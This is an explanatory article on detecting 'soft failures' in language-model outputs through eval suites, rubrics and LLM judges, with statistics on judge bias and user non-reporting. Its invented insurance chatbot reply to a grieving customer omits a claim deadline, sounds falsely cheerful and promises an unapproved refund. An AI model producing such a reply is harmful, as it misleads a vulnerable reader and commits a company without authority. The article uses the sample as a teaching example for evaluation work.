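# Soft failures in language-model outputs and how to detect them

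## What a soft failure is and how outputs are tested

A soft failure is a language-model output that has no mechanical faults and states nothing plainly false, but still fails its reader. It may leave out something the reader needed, hurt them with its tone, commit a company to something the company never agreed to, or address the reader in a way their culture considers rude. A hard failure is one that a fixed rule can detect, such as a crash, a broken file format, or a wrong value where somebody knows the right one.

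Soft failures fall into four kinds. Incompleteness means that information is missing, including context without which a true statement misleads. A failure of tone means that the text sounds wrong to its reader in that situation. Legal risk arises when an output creates an obligation or liability for the organisation that deployed the system or for a reader who acts on it. Cultural misfit covers anything a native reader would find wrong but an outsider would accept. Across all four kinds, failures can be omissions, which leave out something that should be there, or commissions, which wrongly add or alter something.

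"Soft failure" is a practitioners' term without a standard definition. *Soft failure detection*, an unsigned chapter of an online course for engineers, applies it to any output that is technically valid but wrong, unsafe, stale, misleading or against policy, which includes plain factual errors. *Semantic failure*, a glossary entry from the evaluation software company Braintrust, describes much the same thing under another name. Primer's *Hard vs. soft RAG fails* (2024) applies the term to retrieval-augmented generation, where a model answers from documents that a search step has fetched. Testing methods are about as unsettled as the vocabulary. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". The narrower sense of "soft failure", which excludes plain factual errors,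 is more useful to testers because a rule can catch a wrong value when the right answer is known, but mostly can't catch the four kinds above.

### One reply, four failures

The following case is invented, and so are the insurer's rules. A woman in Germany writes to an insurance company's chat assistant. Her father died last week, she says, and he had bought a travel policy for a trip he will not now take. Can the family have the money back? She does not mention when he bought it. The assistant answers in German. In English, the whole reply runs:

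> Hi Anna! Thanks so much for reaching out! Great news: you can cancel a travel policy for a full refund within 14 days of purchase. Just send us the policy number and we'll have your dad's money back to you in no time! Anything else I can help you with today? Have a fantastic day!

The reply correctly says that the company refunds any travel policy cancelled within 14 days of purchase. But the company's terms also include a bereavement exception. If a policyholder dies before travelling, the family can reclaim the premium no matter when he bought the policy, provided they send in the death certificate within 30 days of the death. The reply omits both the exception and its deadline. If the father bought his policy five weeks ago, his daughter may read the 14-day rule and give up, or she may read the promise that follows it and wait for the money. Either way, the reply could lead her to miss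 the 30-day deadline and lose the refund, even though the rule it states is correct.

The other three failures are errors of commission. The tone is too cheerful for a message to someone who is grieving. The message promises a refund before anyone has established that she qualifies, and a court or regulator may hold the company to that promise. The German text also uses her first name and *du*, the pronoun for friends, relatives and children, where an insurer writing to a grieving stranger would ordinarily use *Sie*. The English translation doesn't show this last fault, so any test run on translated outputs would miss it.

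### What an eval suite would make of it

An eval suite is a fixed set of test prompts, with methods for scoring the outputs, that a system must pass before or after release. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of a customer-support suite that tests refunds, cancellations and escalations. It sorts scoring methods by whether code, a model or a person does the grading. Outputs vary from run to run, so a suite usually tries each prompt several times. An assistant that handles a case properly 75% of the time will get it right three times in a row only about 42% of the time. Suppose the insurer's suite includes the daughter's message.

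Exact match compares an output with a single right answer, character for character. It suits tasks with a closed set of answers. Anthropic's *Create strong empirical evaluations*, an older documentation page from the time of the Claude 3 models, uses the example of labelling tweets positive or negative. A free-text reply to a customer has no single right wording, so if the assistant also files each message under a topic, exact match can confirm that it chose "refund" but can't assess the reply.

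Reference overlap is a looser test, in which a formula measures how much of a reference answer, written by a person, reappears in the output. The common ROUGE-L formula finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, allowing other words in between, and balances its length against the length of each text. Suppose the reference is "You can cancel a travel policy for a full refund within 14 days of purchase. After a policyholder's death the family has 30 days to claim." The English version of the insurer's reply contains the first 15 of those 26 words verbatim and also matches "the" and "to" by chance, so it scores about 0.42. A better answer, "Because your father has died, you have 30 days from that date to ask for the money back, even if the usual two weeks have passed," scores about 0.15. The harmful reply scores well above the useful one because it shares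 more of the reference's wording. Scores based on embeddings, where a model turns each text into a list of numbers and a formula compares the lists, tolerate paraphrase. But they may hardly separate a reply that includes the 30-day exception from one that omits it, because both are about the same subject.

Rule checks test for particular features, such as whether the reply is in German, is under 100 words, mentions the 14 days, and contains no banned words or personal data. The insurer's reply passes all of these checks. A rule requiring the phrase "30 days" whenever a customer mentions a death would catch the omission, but somebody would have to think of that case first.

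An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade another model's output. It can assess tone, which rules do badly, but its grade depends heavily on what its prompt contains. In a worked example from Anthropic's older documentation, a judge rates customer-service replies from 1 to 5 for a target tone, such as empathetic or patient. The judge receives the reply and the target tone but not the customer's message. A judge set up that way would have no way to tell that someone had died, and it could reasonably give the insurer's warm note a 4.

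The newer guide contains a refund case of its own, in which a judge must confirm that the agent showed empathy for the customer's frustration, explained the resolution clearly and based its answer on the policy it had looked up. With grief in place of frustration, the insurer's reply should fail on empathy. It would probably pass on the other two points, since the 14-day rule really is in the policy. Anthropic offers the case only as an illustration, and for research agents the same guide recommends coverage checks, which list the key facts a good answer must include. With the bereavement exception on such a list, a judge would have something to look for. (Judges also have biases of their own, and a team has to test for those before it relies on the scores.)

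Human ratings come closest to the reader's own experience, but their value depends on who the rater is. A claims handler would notice the missing exception, a lawyer would notice the promise, and any adult German speaker would notice the *du*. A crowdsourced rater who had the reply but not the policy terms would find it friendly and relevant. The older documentation describes human grading as the most flexible and highest-quality method, but slow and expensive, and advises developers to avoid it if possible.

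### How to measure a check

To find out whether any of these checks works, a tester needs a set of outputs for which qualified people have already settled which ones fail. Suppose they have done this for 1,000 replies, and an LLM judge then flags the ones it considers bad. The numbers are again invented:

| | Truly fails | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags it | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Judge passes it | 10 | 855 | 865 |
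| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The **base rate** is the share of all outputs that truly fail (here 50 of 1,000, or 5%). The **detection rate** is the share of truly failing outputs that the check flags (40 of 50, or 80%). The **false-alarm rate** is the share of sound outputs that the check flags (95 of 950, or 10%). **Flag precision** is the share of flagged outputs that truly fail (40 of 135, or about 30%), so a reviewer who goes through every flagged output will find nothing wrong with about seven in ten.

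Flag precision depends on both the judge and the base rate. If only 10 of 1,000 replies fail and the judge performs as before, it flags 8 of those 10 and 99 of the 990 sound replies, so flag precision drops to about 7%. A judge that looks useful on a test set full of known failures can therefore overwhelm reviewers with false flags on ordinary traffic.

A check's **operating point** is its detection rate and false-alarm rate together, here 80% and 10%. A judge that gives scores has a different operating point for each threshold a tester might use to flag outputs. A stricter threshold catches more failures but also raises more false alarms. **AUC**, the area under the curve that joins these points, summarizes all the thresholds in one number. It is the chance that the check ranks a random failing output as worse than a random sound one, so 0.5 is a coin flip and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. AUC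 lets a tester compare two judges without fixing a threshold, but it doesn't show how many false alarms to expect in use.

All of this assumes that people agree on which replies fail. **Cohen's kappa** measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. A kappa of 0 means they agree no more than expected by chance, and 1 means they agree perfectly. Suppose two reviewers each fail 10% of replies at random. They will both pass 81% of the replies and both fail 1%, so they will agree on 82% by chance. If two real reviewers also fail 10% each but agree on 91%, they have covered half the distance from 82% to 100%, so their kappa is 0.5. When failures are rare, raw agreement nearly always looks high, so kappa is the better measure to ask for.

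### Why soft failures get through

A judge that checks the insurer's reply for bad sentences will not find the missing exception, because an omission leaves no text to point at. *OBLIQ-Bench* (2026), a test of search systems, includes a task based on this difficulty. The system must find conversations in which a model dropped part of an instruction without saying so or made some other unrequested change, and no word in the transcript marks the failure. Scoring methods can make the problem worse. *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026), a grading scheme for financial work, describes how a model that omits a section of a profile still scores well on the parts it completed. Language models are also measurably worse at noticing what is absent from a text than what is present.

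An output often violates a standard that lies outside the text itself. A rater has to check the insurer's terms to find the exception, the law to see why the promise is dangerous, German usage to see why *du* offends, and what the customer had just written to see why the tone is wrong. When the text is fluent, the rater has little reason to check. In *LLM Forensic Evaluation*, Nias, Aryal and colleagues had people rate 240 model outputs from maritime and military decision-support scenarios on five-point scales. Average scores for plausibility and for actionability (whether the output proposed clear steps) were between 3.4 and 4.2, but the average for showing the sources and assumptions behind an answer was 2.43.

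Qualified readers also disagree. In the same study, Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that handles several raters and ordered scales, was only 0.04 to 0.23. These values are low partly because few raters shared many items. Among pairs who shared at least five, agreement on some scales was much higher, with a weighted kappa of 0.76 for actionability. The study is small and its scenarios are very different from customer service. Still, raters agreed more on whether an output proposed clear actions than on whether it explained itself adequately, and judgements of completeness and tone seem more like judgements of explanation.

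Disagreement matters because standard advice tells teams to leave disputed cases out. According to Anthropic, a good test task is one on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. Microsoft's *Decide what to evaluate first* tells teams to defer an issue if it is not visible in the output or if two reviewers would score it differently. This is sensible for a first suite, where noisy scores would be uninformative, but it postpones most soft failures, since omissions are not visible in the output and reviewers differ on tone. Microsoft's guide also gives priority to outputs that people act on and to failures that could lead to a wrong action, and by those criteria the insurer's reply belongs in the suite from the start. If a team follows only the exclusions, its tests can pass while users still run into trouble, which the practitioners' guide *AI Evals* lists among its readers'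 common problems.

Users also rarely complain. The daughter has no way of knowing that the exception exists, so she cannot object that it is missing. *Soft failure detection* makes the same argument using its own invented example, a refund assistant, and recommends treating complaints as a reason to investigate, never as the monitoring system. There is one large measurement of how much complaints miss.

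### Invisible failures in WildChat

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) analysed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT transcripts from April 2023 to May 2024. Users got free access in exchange for letting researchers publish their conversations without names.

Language models labelled the conversations in two stages. First, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 separately tagged each conversation with signals such as "user corrects AI", "under-delivered" or "silent assumption". Then Opus 4.6 inferred from those signals whether the conversation contained a failure and whether the user had reacted to it. A failure counted as visible if the user corrected the model, showed frustration or repeated the request, and as invisible if the user did not catch it or react. Conversations with both kinds of failure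 counted as mixed.

The models tagged 63% of the conversations as failures. Of these, 79% were invisible, 12% visible and 9% mixed. So out of every 100 conversations, about 50 went wrong without any sign from the user, and in about 13 the user objected to at least part of what went wrong.

The reliability of these figures depends on the labels. On the final verdict, annotators reached a kappa of 0.84 when they worked from the signal reports alone and 0.62 when they worked from the raw transcripts. So the second stage is repeatable, but that is little evidence that the signals themselves were right. Agreement on individual signals varied widely, from a kappa of 0.70 for whether the user had corrected the model to 0.20 for whether the model had made a silent assumption, even though raw agreement on the latter was 81%. The most common pattern of invisible failure was what the paper calls the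 walkaway, where the user leaves with the goal unmet and without complaint. Annotators working from raw transcripts agreed on it with a kappa of only 0.16, which is not surprising, since satisfied users also stop typing.

That ambiguity affects the headline number because 63% of the conversations had a single turn, so the user never sent a later message that could have contained an objection. Among conversations with more than one turn, the invisible share falls to 50%. That is probably the better figure for a product whose users tend to send more than one message.

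An earlier version of the paper offers a rough check on the method. It used a single model, told to leave out doubtful signals, to tag 168,563 WildChat conversations. The model found a failed goal in 18% of them, and 78% of those failures were invisible, meaning that users let them pass. Changing the labelling procedure and the sample more than tripled the failure rate, to 63%, but barely changed the invisible share. The 63% is therefore best read as the product of one rather strict procedure. The invisible share looks more robust, though both versions drew on the same large pool of one-turn conversations.

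The study measures how rarely people object when an output fails them for any reason, so neither number is a count of soft failures in the narrow sense. The paper's definition of "invisible" includes wrong answers that the user believed, and one of its main patterns, the confidence trap, consists entirely of such answers. The closest match to a soft failure is the silent mismatch, a competent answer to a question the user did not ask.

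The original replies came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 single-turn prompts to four newer models (GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6). The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the old replies to under 10% for the newer models. This improvement is larger than the earlier version of the paper had suggested, which estimated that 94% of the failures rooted in how model and user interact would persist with a more capable model. However, three of the four new models also served as annotators, so they were partly judging their own replies. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but this means little here because no user was present to react to the new replies.

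The rerun better shows which problems remain. Drifting off topic fell from 3.7% of the old replies to none of Sonnet's. Answering without first asking for a needed clarification fell from 39.5% to 21.7%, and silent assumptions fell from 15.8% to 10.0%, but giving the user more than they requested rose from 17.2% to 27.9%. Annotators agreed poorly on these last three signals, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The crude faults have largely gone, and much of what remains depends on judging what the particular user needed.

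The users who complain are not a random sample either. In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) applied the same failure labels to about 27,000 WildChat conversations running up to July 2025 and had a model rate how skilfully each user worked with the chatbot. They first set aside two bulk patterns, including a viral recipe for writing image prompts that made up about a sixth of the sample. WildChat's traffic is unusual enough that no company should expect its own failure rate to match. Among the most fluent users, 64% of conversations contained a failure and 59% of those failures were visible, compared with 24% and 12% among the least fluent. That means about 38 in 100 conversations with the most fluent users contain a failure that the user plainly reacted to, against about 3 in 100 with the least fluent. An insurer that builds its tests from complaints will mostly be testing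 for what bothers people who are good at using chatbots, and someone writing in the week after her father's death may well not be one of them.

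## Writing the criteria an output is judged by

Because users report so few soft failures, a team has to find them by reading outputs. The team then has to describe them in terms more specific than "this answer is bad", so that a second grader can apply them. A criterion is one statement that an output must satisfy, such as "gives the deadline for claiming", and a rubric is the list of criteria that graders use. A good criterion covers something the reader would care about and is clear enough that two people applying it separately reach the same verdict.

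### From notes to criteria

Someone who knows the subject reads a sample of real outputs alongside the messages that prompted them. For each bad output, they write a short note, such as "didn't mention the bereavement rule" or "sounds like an advert". They don't choose from a ready-made list, because that would steer them towards known faults. Then they group the notes into types, such as missing policy terms or the wrong tone.

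Developers often skip this work because it is slow and they trust their scores, according to *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tried giving the work to a language model. The model writes a note on the main issue in each output, then goes through the notes one at a time, filing each under an existing type of issue or opening a new one. On 297 outputs that the researchers had annotated themselves, the strongest models named the same issue as the researchers about two thirds of the time, with another model deciding what counted as the same. But the method only looks at outputs that already scored badly on the task's usual metric, and its prompt asks for a "clearly visible issue". Both restrictions could make it miss a fluent reply that leaves something out.

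Each group of notes becomes a criterion, with one passing and one failing example, ideally close to the boundary. *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024) found that people refining criteria for an LLM judge commonly made them more specific. In a task about inclusive emails, some users defined "inclusive" and "not inclusive". Others broadened the wording to allow for more cultural practices, a reminder that a very precise criterion can fail good replies.

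The next step is to grade each criterion by severity. A practitioner interviewed for *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) distinguished criteria where some failure is acceptable from those where "this must absolutely pass". Three grades (minor, major and critical) are usually enough, and one critical failure fails the whole output. Without grades, a team will tend to average the results, and a reply that meets six of seven criteria will score 86% even if the one it fails is about the deadline.

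Two people then grade the same fresh outputs separately and compute Cohen's kappa for each criterion. Where kappa is low, they go through the outputs they disagreed on. They may find that the wording is ambiguous, that one of them lacked a fact, or that they want different things from the reply. In the last case, someone with authority has to decide. A criterion can have high agreement and still miss the failure it was meant to catch. For example, graders would agree almost perfectly on whether a condolence message "contains the word *sorry*", but a message that said "sorry" and then turned cheerful would pass.

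*Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026), a method for deriving criteria from experts' comments on documents, gives a model a sensible order of preference for revising the list of criteria. The model should first sharpen the boundaries between existing criteria. It should add a new one when a recurring concern fits nowhere, even if the list gets longer, and merge two only if they are true duplicates. These instructions would serve a human editor equally well.

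### Criteria drift

In practice, people repeat these steps several times. Shankar and colleagues asked nine practitioners to build automatic checks for a model that picked out well-known names from 100 tweets. The participants' criteria changed as they graded, which the researchers called criteria drift. Some wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted the ones they had. Two participants at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, then decided that it was enough if most of the items were proper nouns. Another noticed that the model sometimes wrote "Nike" where the tweet had "#Nike", and had to work out whether the rule against hashtags covered the name or only the symbol. This participant thought it was hard to know such things before seeing the outputs.

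People need criteria to grade outputs, but they have to grade some outputs to find out what their criteria are. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they thought was fine, to be consistent with their earlier grades. It is better to regrade the earlier outputs whenever a criterion changes. Two of the nine participants graded some outputs before choosing any criteria and found it very useful, and another wished the tool had made everyone look at 20 outputs first.

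But drift isn't always learning. The proper-noun change relaxed the standard to fit what the model was producing. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), which compared criteria from domain experts, lay users and models, found that some themes became less common once people had seen outputs, and questioned how much of the change was genuine drift and how much was a response to those particular outputs. This matters a great deal for omissions, because if every reply in the sample leaves out the bereavement exception, reading more replies will not bring it to mind. An expert should therefore use the policy terms to write down what a good answer must contain before seeing any outputs. The team can then add what it learns from reading them.

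Later tools are designed to allow for drift and try to make use of it. In *iRULER* (2026), people who applied their own rubrics to samples of writing found logical flaws in the rubrics and sharpened the descriptions of each level. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), one user of a scoring tool called Attune added a criterion for the patient's age after noticing that blood loss is more serious in children, and others deleted criteria that were redundant or too specific. After this early phase, participants treated the criteria as a fixed reference for later adjustments. Shankar and colleagues doubted that criteria ever fully settle, because they depend on the outputs, which change with a new model. The two views are compatible if a team keeps its rubric stable while the system is stable and revisits it when the model or prompt changes.

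### One scale, a fixed rubric or a checklist for each prompt

The simplest option is a single scale for overall quality, such as 1 to 5. It needs almost no preparation, works on any prompt, and lets a grader penalise a fault that nobody thought to list. But one grader's 3 may be another's 4, and the developer can't tell from a low score what to fix. A warm tone can also offset a missing deadline in the score without anyone noticing.

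A fixed analytic rubric applies the same few criteria to every output and scores each separately. The insurer could use it to track tone or unauthorised promises from one release to the next, and to measure how well graders agree on each criterion. It works less well for content, because a completeness criterion that has to fit every message can only be something like "includes everything this customer needs to know", which leaves the grader to work out what the customer needs.

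A checklist written for each prompt does that work in advance. "Says that the family has 30 days from the death" is a yes-or-no question that even a grader who has never read the policy can answer. The price is expert time for every prompt, so checklists suit an eval suite much better than live traffic. Scores are also harder to compare between prompts, because one checklist may be more demanding than another, and a checklist with an item missing will pass a reply with the same thing missing. (The section on missing information has measured results for rubric types on medical answers.)

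The three can be combined. Tone, promises and forms of address recur in every conversation and suit a fixed rubric, while the facts that a reply must include belong in a checklist. An open question, "Is anything else wrong with this reply?", is also worth keeping, with space for a note. It would make a poor score, but the notes can be used in the next revision.

### Who writes them

Different people notice different faults. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, lay users paid more attention to clarity, readability, format and tone than to technical correctness. The insurer would want a claims handler to write the content criteria and German-speaking customers to comment on how the replies sound. Turning legal duties into criteria is a lawyer's job, discussed in the section on legal risk.

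Experts are expensive, so teams often ask a model for a first draft of the criteria. In the study by Shankar and colleagues, eight of the nine participants were pleasantly surprised by how well the suggested criteria matched what they wanted. The researchers also compared checks built from criteria they had chosen themselves with those of a fully automatic system. On product descriptions, four checks with human-chosen criteria caught 73% of failures, while nine automatic checks caught 49%, at the same false-alarm rate of 39%. On medical transcripts, both sets caught 33%, but the human-guided set used three checks and the automatic one used five. The researchers had also graded the outputs, which gave the human-guided sets an advantage. Still, much of the benefit seems to have come from leaving out unnecessary checks.

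A study of merger due diligence, in which advisers review a company's documents before a deal, also found that choosing among criteria was the weak point. In *The Coverage Selection Gap*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol draft criteria for four tasks kept out of development. Senior practitioners had already written a rubric of 58 to 73 criteria for each task, which the model did not see. The model searched the documents freely, then clause by clause, then by following each person or company from one document to another, and then by starting from individual facts. A last step restored figures and dates that the drafts had lost. The resulting pools held 336 to 478 criteria per task and covered, on average, 87.6% of what the practitioners had asked for.

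A pool of 400 criteria is too large to grade with, so the researchers ranked each pool automatically. A criterion scored higher the more it resembled its five nearest neighbours in the pool, on the assumption that recurring requirements probably matter. The table compares this ranking with one made with access to the experts' rubric.

| Criteria kept | Share of expert criteria covered, automatic ranking | Share covered, ranking that could see the expert rubric |
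|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.243 | 0.816 |
| 60 | 0.349 | 0.876 |
| 200 | 0.722 | 0.876 |

Karkehabadi and colleagues call the difference the coverage-selection gap. It arises because near-duplicates raise each other's rank, so versions of the same few requirements fill the top of the list, while an important requirement that appeared only once drops down the list. A bereavement exception that takes up one sentence of an insurer's terms could easily be ranked too low this way. Two attempts to have a language model prune the set made it worse overall.

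The gap probably overstates what better ranking could achieve, since no ranker in real use can see the answer. Resemblance to neighbours is also a crude measure of importance. A single request to the same model, with no pool or ranking, covered about 78% of the expert criteria, although the paper does not report how long those lists were. The exact figures are provisional, because there were only four tasks and the same model decided whether two criteria matched, with no human check. The results on drafting may be more useful to a team. Each new way of searching the documents added 6 to 10 percentage points of coverage, whereas generating more criteria in the same ways added at most 1.5. A model can search the documents in several ways and group duplicate criteria, and an expert can then choose among them.

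### Why a model's list has gaps

A model may recognise every item that belongs on a list and still fail to write the list. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with tasks where the right set is known exactly. In one, a model saw 15 words and a rule such as "contains a double letter", and either judged the words one at a time or listed every word that fit. The researchers scored both with F1, which combines the share of correct items found with the share of chosen items that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect answer. The largest open model, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 0.77 when judging and 0.48 when listing. The smallest, with 3 billion parameters, scored 0.60 and 0.26.

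Judging and listing draw on the same knowledge, but to judge, the model only has to answer one question about a given word. To list, it has to choose each next word and decide when to stop, without having checked the words it leaves out. Small models often miscopied words, which explains some of the difference. But when a 14-billion-parameter model could tick a box beside each word instead, its score rose only from 0.40 to 0.53, well below the 0.76 it reached by judging. The three smaller Qwen models all scored at least 0.97 when asked to write the rule as a short program, so misunderstanding the rule wasn't the problem either.

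These results come from models that answered without reasoning first. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.1's gap on the word task fell from 0.26 to 0.01, presumably because it could work through the words one by one before answering. This helps when there is a short rule to apply. Models also wrote test suites for programs, which required them to work out the correct behaviour from a description. On this task, reasoning cut Claude Opus 4.8's gap from 0.27 to 0.10 but did not improve GPT-5.1's. None of these tasks involves writing a rubric for prose, but deciding what a reply to a bereaved customer must contain looks much more like writing a test suite than like the word task.

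Asking a model to review the list doesn't help much with missing entries. Chen and colleagues planted errors in sets of synonyms and asked models to correct them. Two mid-sized models removed 71% and 86% of the wrong entries but restored only 10% and 15% of the missing ones. GPT-5.1 looked better at first, but it also added entries to lists that were already complete. After allowing for this on the word task, the researchers could not distinguish its success at finding missing entries from a general tendency to add entries. Repeated review tends to remove wrong entries without making the list more complete, because a missing entry, like an omission in a reply, leaves nothing on the page to question.

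A better way to test criteria is to apply them to outputs already known to be good or bad. Model-written test suites often contained invented requirements, and rejected 58–92% of correct programs as a result. When the researchers discarded every suite that failed a program they knew to be correct, wrong rejections fell to 5% or less, although only 5–39% of the suites were left. The insurer could likewise test its rubric on a reply that a claims handler has approved. If that reply fails, the rubric probably contains an invented requirement. The insurer could also test a reply known to be harmful. If it passes every criterion, one must be missing.

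### When the wording gives away the verdict

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) found that the text of a criterion alone can predict an LLM judge's verdict. They used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by clinicians, and had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, judge whether answers met the criteria. They then trained a classifier to predict the verdicts from the criteria, without showing it the conversations or answers. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on passes and on fails, was between 0.80 and 0.88, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

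This doesn't prove that the judge ignored the answers, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. More answers will fail "names the correct starting dose" than "gives general advice", so even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable. Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge this problem and do not claim to have shown a cause.

A second experiment is stronger evidence against this judge. The researchers took 493 pairs of answers, one written to satisfy a criterion and one to violate it. The judge got both right in 38% of pairs and both wrong in 18%, and gave the two answers the same verdict in the remaining 44%. When the researchers reversed the criteria but kept the same answers, the verdict flipped in only 17% of cases for one model's answers and 32% for another's. This reversal test is harder to interpret, because an answer that never mentions a drug fails both "recommends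 the drug" and "advises against the drug", and most of the verdicts that did not flip were double failures of this kind. The judge was also very small by current standards, so the figures are weak evidence about how a stronger one would perform.

A team can use the paired test with little extra work, since it has already written a passing and a failing example for each criterion. If a judge can't tell the two apart, it isn't ready to apply that criterion. Criteria that the judge marked as failed tended to be longer and used "not" and "fail" more often. Criteria that describe a fault, such as "fails to mention the dose", could explain this pattern, because a good answer doesn't meet them. Even so, verdicts are easier to keep track of if every criterion describes something a good reply does, so that a pass always means the same thing.

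### A rubric for the insurer's reply

The table turns the insurance case into seven criteria. The last column shows what a grader would have to know beyond the reply itself.

| | Criterion | Would pass | Fails in the actual reply | Severity | Facts the reply does not contain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Says that the family can claim the premium back after the death, whenever he bought the policy | "You can claim even if he bought it months ago" | Gives only the 14-day rule | Critical | Policy terms |
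| 2 | Gives the deadline of 30 days from the death | "Please write to us within 30 days of his death" | No deadline | Critical | Policy terms |
| 3 | Asks for the death certificate | "Please enclose the death certificate" | "Just send us the policy number" | Major | Policy terms |
| 4 | Leaves the decision on payment open until a claims handler has approved it | "A colleague will check your claim" | "We'll have your dad's money back to you in no time" | Critical | Whether anyone has approved the claim |
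| 5 | Acknowledges the death before turning to procedure | "I am sorry that your father has died" | "Thanks so much for reaching out!" | Minor | The customer's message |
| 6 | Keeps to a sober tone throughout | A plain greeting and close | "Great news", "Have a fantastic day!" | Major | The customer's message |
| 7 | Uses *Sie* and avoids her first name | *Bitte senden Sie uns …* | "Hi Anna" and *du* | Major | None, for someone who reads German |

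A grader given only the reply and general questions about completeness and tone could settle only the last row. Writing the facts into the criteria lets a judge apply Row 2 without opening the policy, because the row already contains the 30 days. A fixed rubric would need a general criterion such as "gives every deadline that applies", and the judge would also need the terms and the customer's message. Row 4 still depends on the state of the claim. In a test, the team can specify that nobody has approved it, but a judge of live conversations would need access to the claims record.

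An earlier draft might have included the criterion "asks when the father bought the policy", since the reply applies a 14-day rule although the purchase date is unknown. The claims handler would strike it out, because the date makes no difference under the bereavement exception. Rows 1 and 4 should also be used together, because a reply such as "A colleague will contact you about the policy" promises nothing and passes row 4, but leaves the daughter no better informed.

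The rubric still needs testing on other replies. The better answer from the previous section, which begins "Because your father has died, you have 30 days", passes rows 1 and 2 but fails row 3 because it doesn't mention the certificate. Two graders could easily disagree on row 5 about whether the sentence acknowledges the death or merely uses it as a reason. If the team wants sympathy, row 5 should read "expresses sympathy for the death before turning to procedure", and the graders should recheck any replies they have already marked.

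## Testing an LLM judge before relying on its scores

Once two people can apply a rubric and mostly agree, a team will usually want a language model to apply it to the next ten thousand replies, mainly because a model costs less. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) gives GPT-5.4's April 2026 list price as $2.50 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one). If the rubric, policy terms, customer's message and reply total 2,000 tokens, 10,000 verdicts cost about $50, plus a little for the output. A claims handler who needs three minutes per reply would take 500 hours. The judge can also regrade everything after each change to the assistant. None of this helps if its verdicts are wrong, so the team has to test the judge first.

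### How a judge produces a score

Ordinary code inserts the instructions, the rubric, the customer's message, any reference material and the reply into the judge's prompt. In single-output grading, the model scores the reply or marks it pass or fail on each criterion. In pairwise judging, the prompt contains two replies, and the model picks the better one or declares a tie. Pairwise judging suits a choice between two versions of an assistant. A search for soft failures mostly needs single-output grading, because the better of two replies may still leave out the bereavement exception.

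The code then has to extract a verdict from the model's output, a step called parsing. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) studied Arena-Hard Auto, a public benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. Their judges compared two answers on five criteria, considered how much each mattered, and finished with one of five labels, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. When the code found no label, it recorded "no preference". A similar default in a release check could turn an unreadable verdict into a pass, so it is better to count parsing failures separately.

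Finally, the code aggregates the verdicts, for example into a pass rate. Some prompts also ask the model for an overall verdict. Feuer and colleagues checked whether such verdicts followed from the judge's own scores on the five criteria. Their best formula for predicting the verdict from those scores left 26% of the variation unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with reasoning switched off. These are old judges, but the problem is easy to avoid by having the code work out the overall verdict from the separate criteria. A critical failure will then always fail the reply, as the rubric requires.

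A judge can correctly identify a problem and still have no effect if the release check ignores its output. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examined an assistant that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The assistant's judge had three criteria: understanding the customer's intent, brand voice and personalisation. In 220 test conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug 125 times. Of these notes, 114 concerned the shopping cart or the order confirmation step, and the judge filed 113 of those under brand voice because no criterion fitted better. None of the notes could block a release, because the release check responded only to hangs and hard-coded tests. In one batch of 100 conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects and the release check flagged none. The paper's headline figure, that the system caught about one problem in five, therefore reflects how the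 system used the judge's output at least as much as the judge itself.

### Five biases

A judge is biased if its verdict depends on something that should make no difference. To test for a bias, the team changes only that feature of the output and counts how many verdicts change. It also needs to rerun the judge on the unchanged outputs, because some verdicts change by chance. For the typical 2026 judge in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), 96–99% of verdicts stayed the same on a plain rerun.

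A judge that compares two answers may favour one because of its position. This happens most when the answers are close in quality, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), presumably because the content then gives the judge little reason to prefer either. Norman and colleagues ran 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of answer pairs with human preferences, and showed each pair in both orders. An unbiased judge would pick the first answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of that, but Gemini 2.5 Flash was off by 12.5 points and the small Qwen 3 8B by 19.2.

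A judge can also score well on this measure while changing many individual verdicts, because its leanings toward the first and second positions cancel out. Among the 16 judges for which Norman and colleagues tracked individual verdicts, the median judge changed 9% of them when the order was reversed, and 17% on a harder benchmark. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the weakest judge changed 32% and the stronger MiniMax models 12–15%. Position bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4 points off on MT-Bench, but when *BayesJudge* (2026) had it compare summaries, it chose the same position in both orders 795 times, 794 of them the second position.

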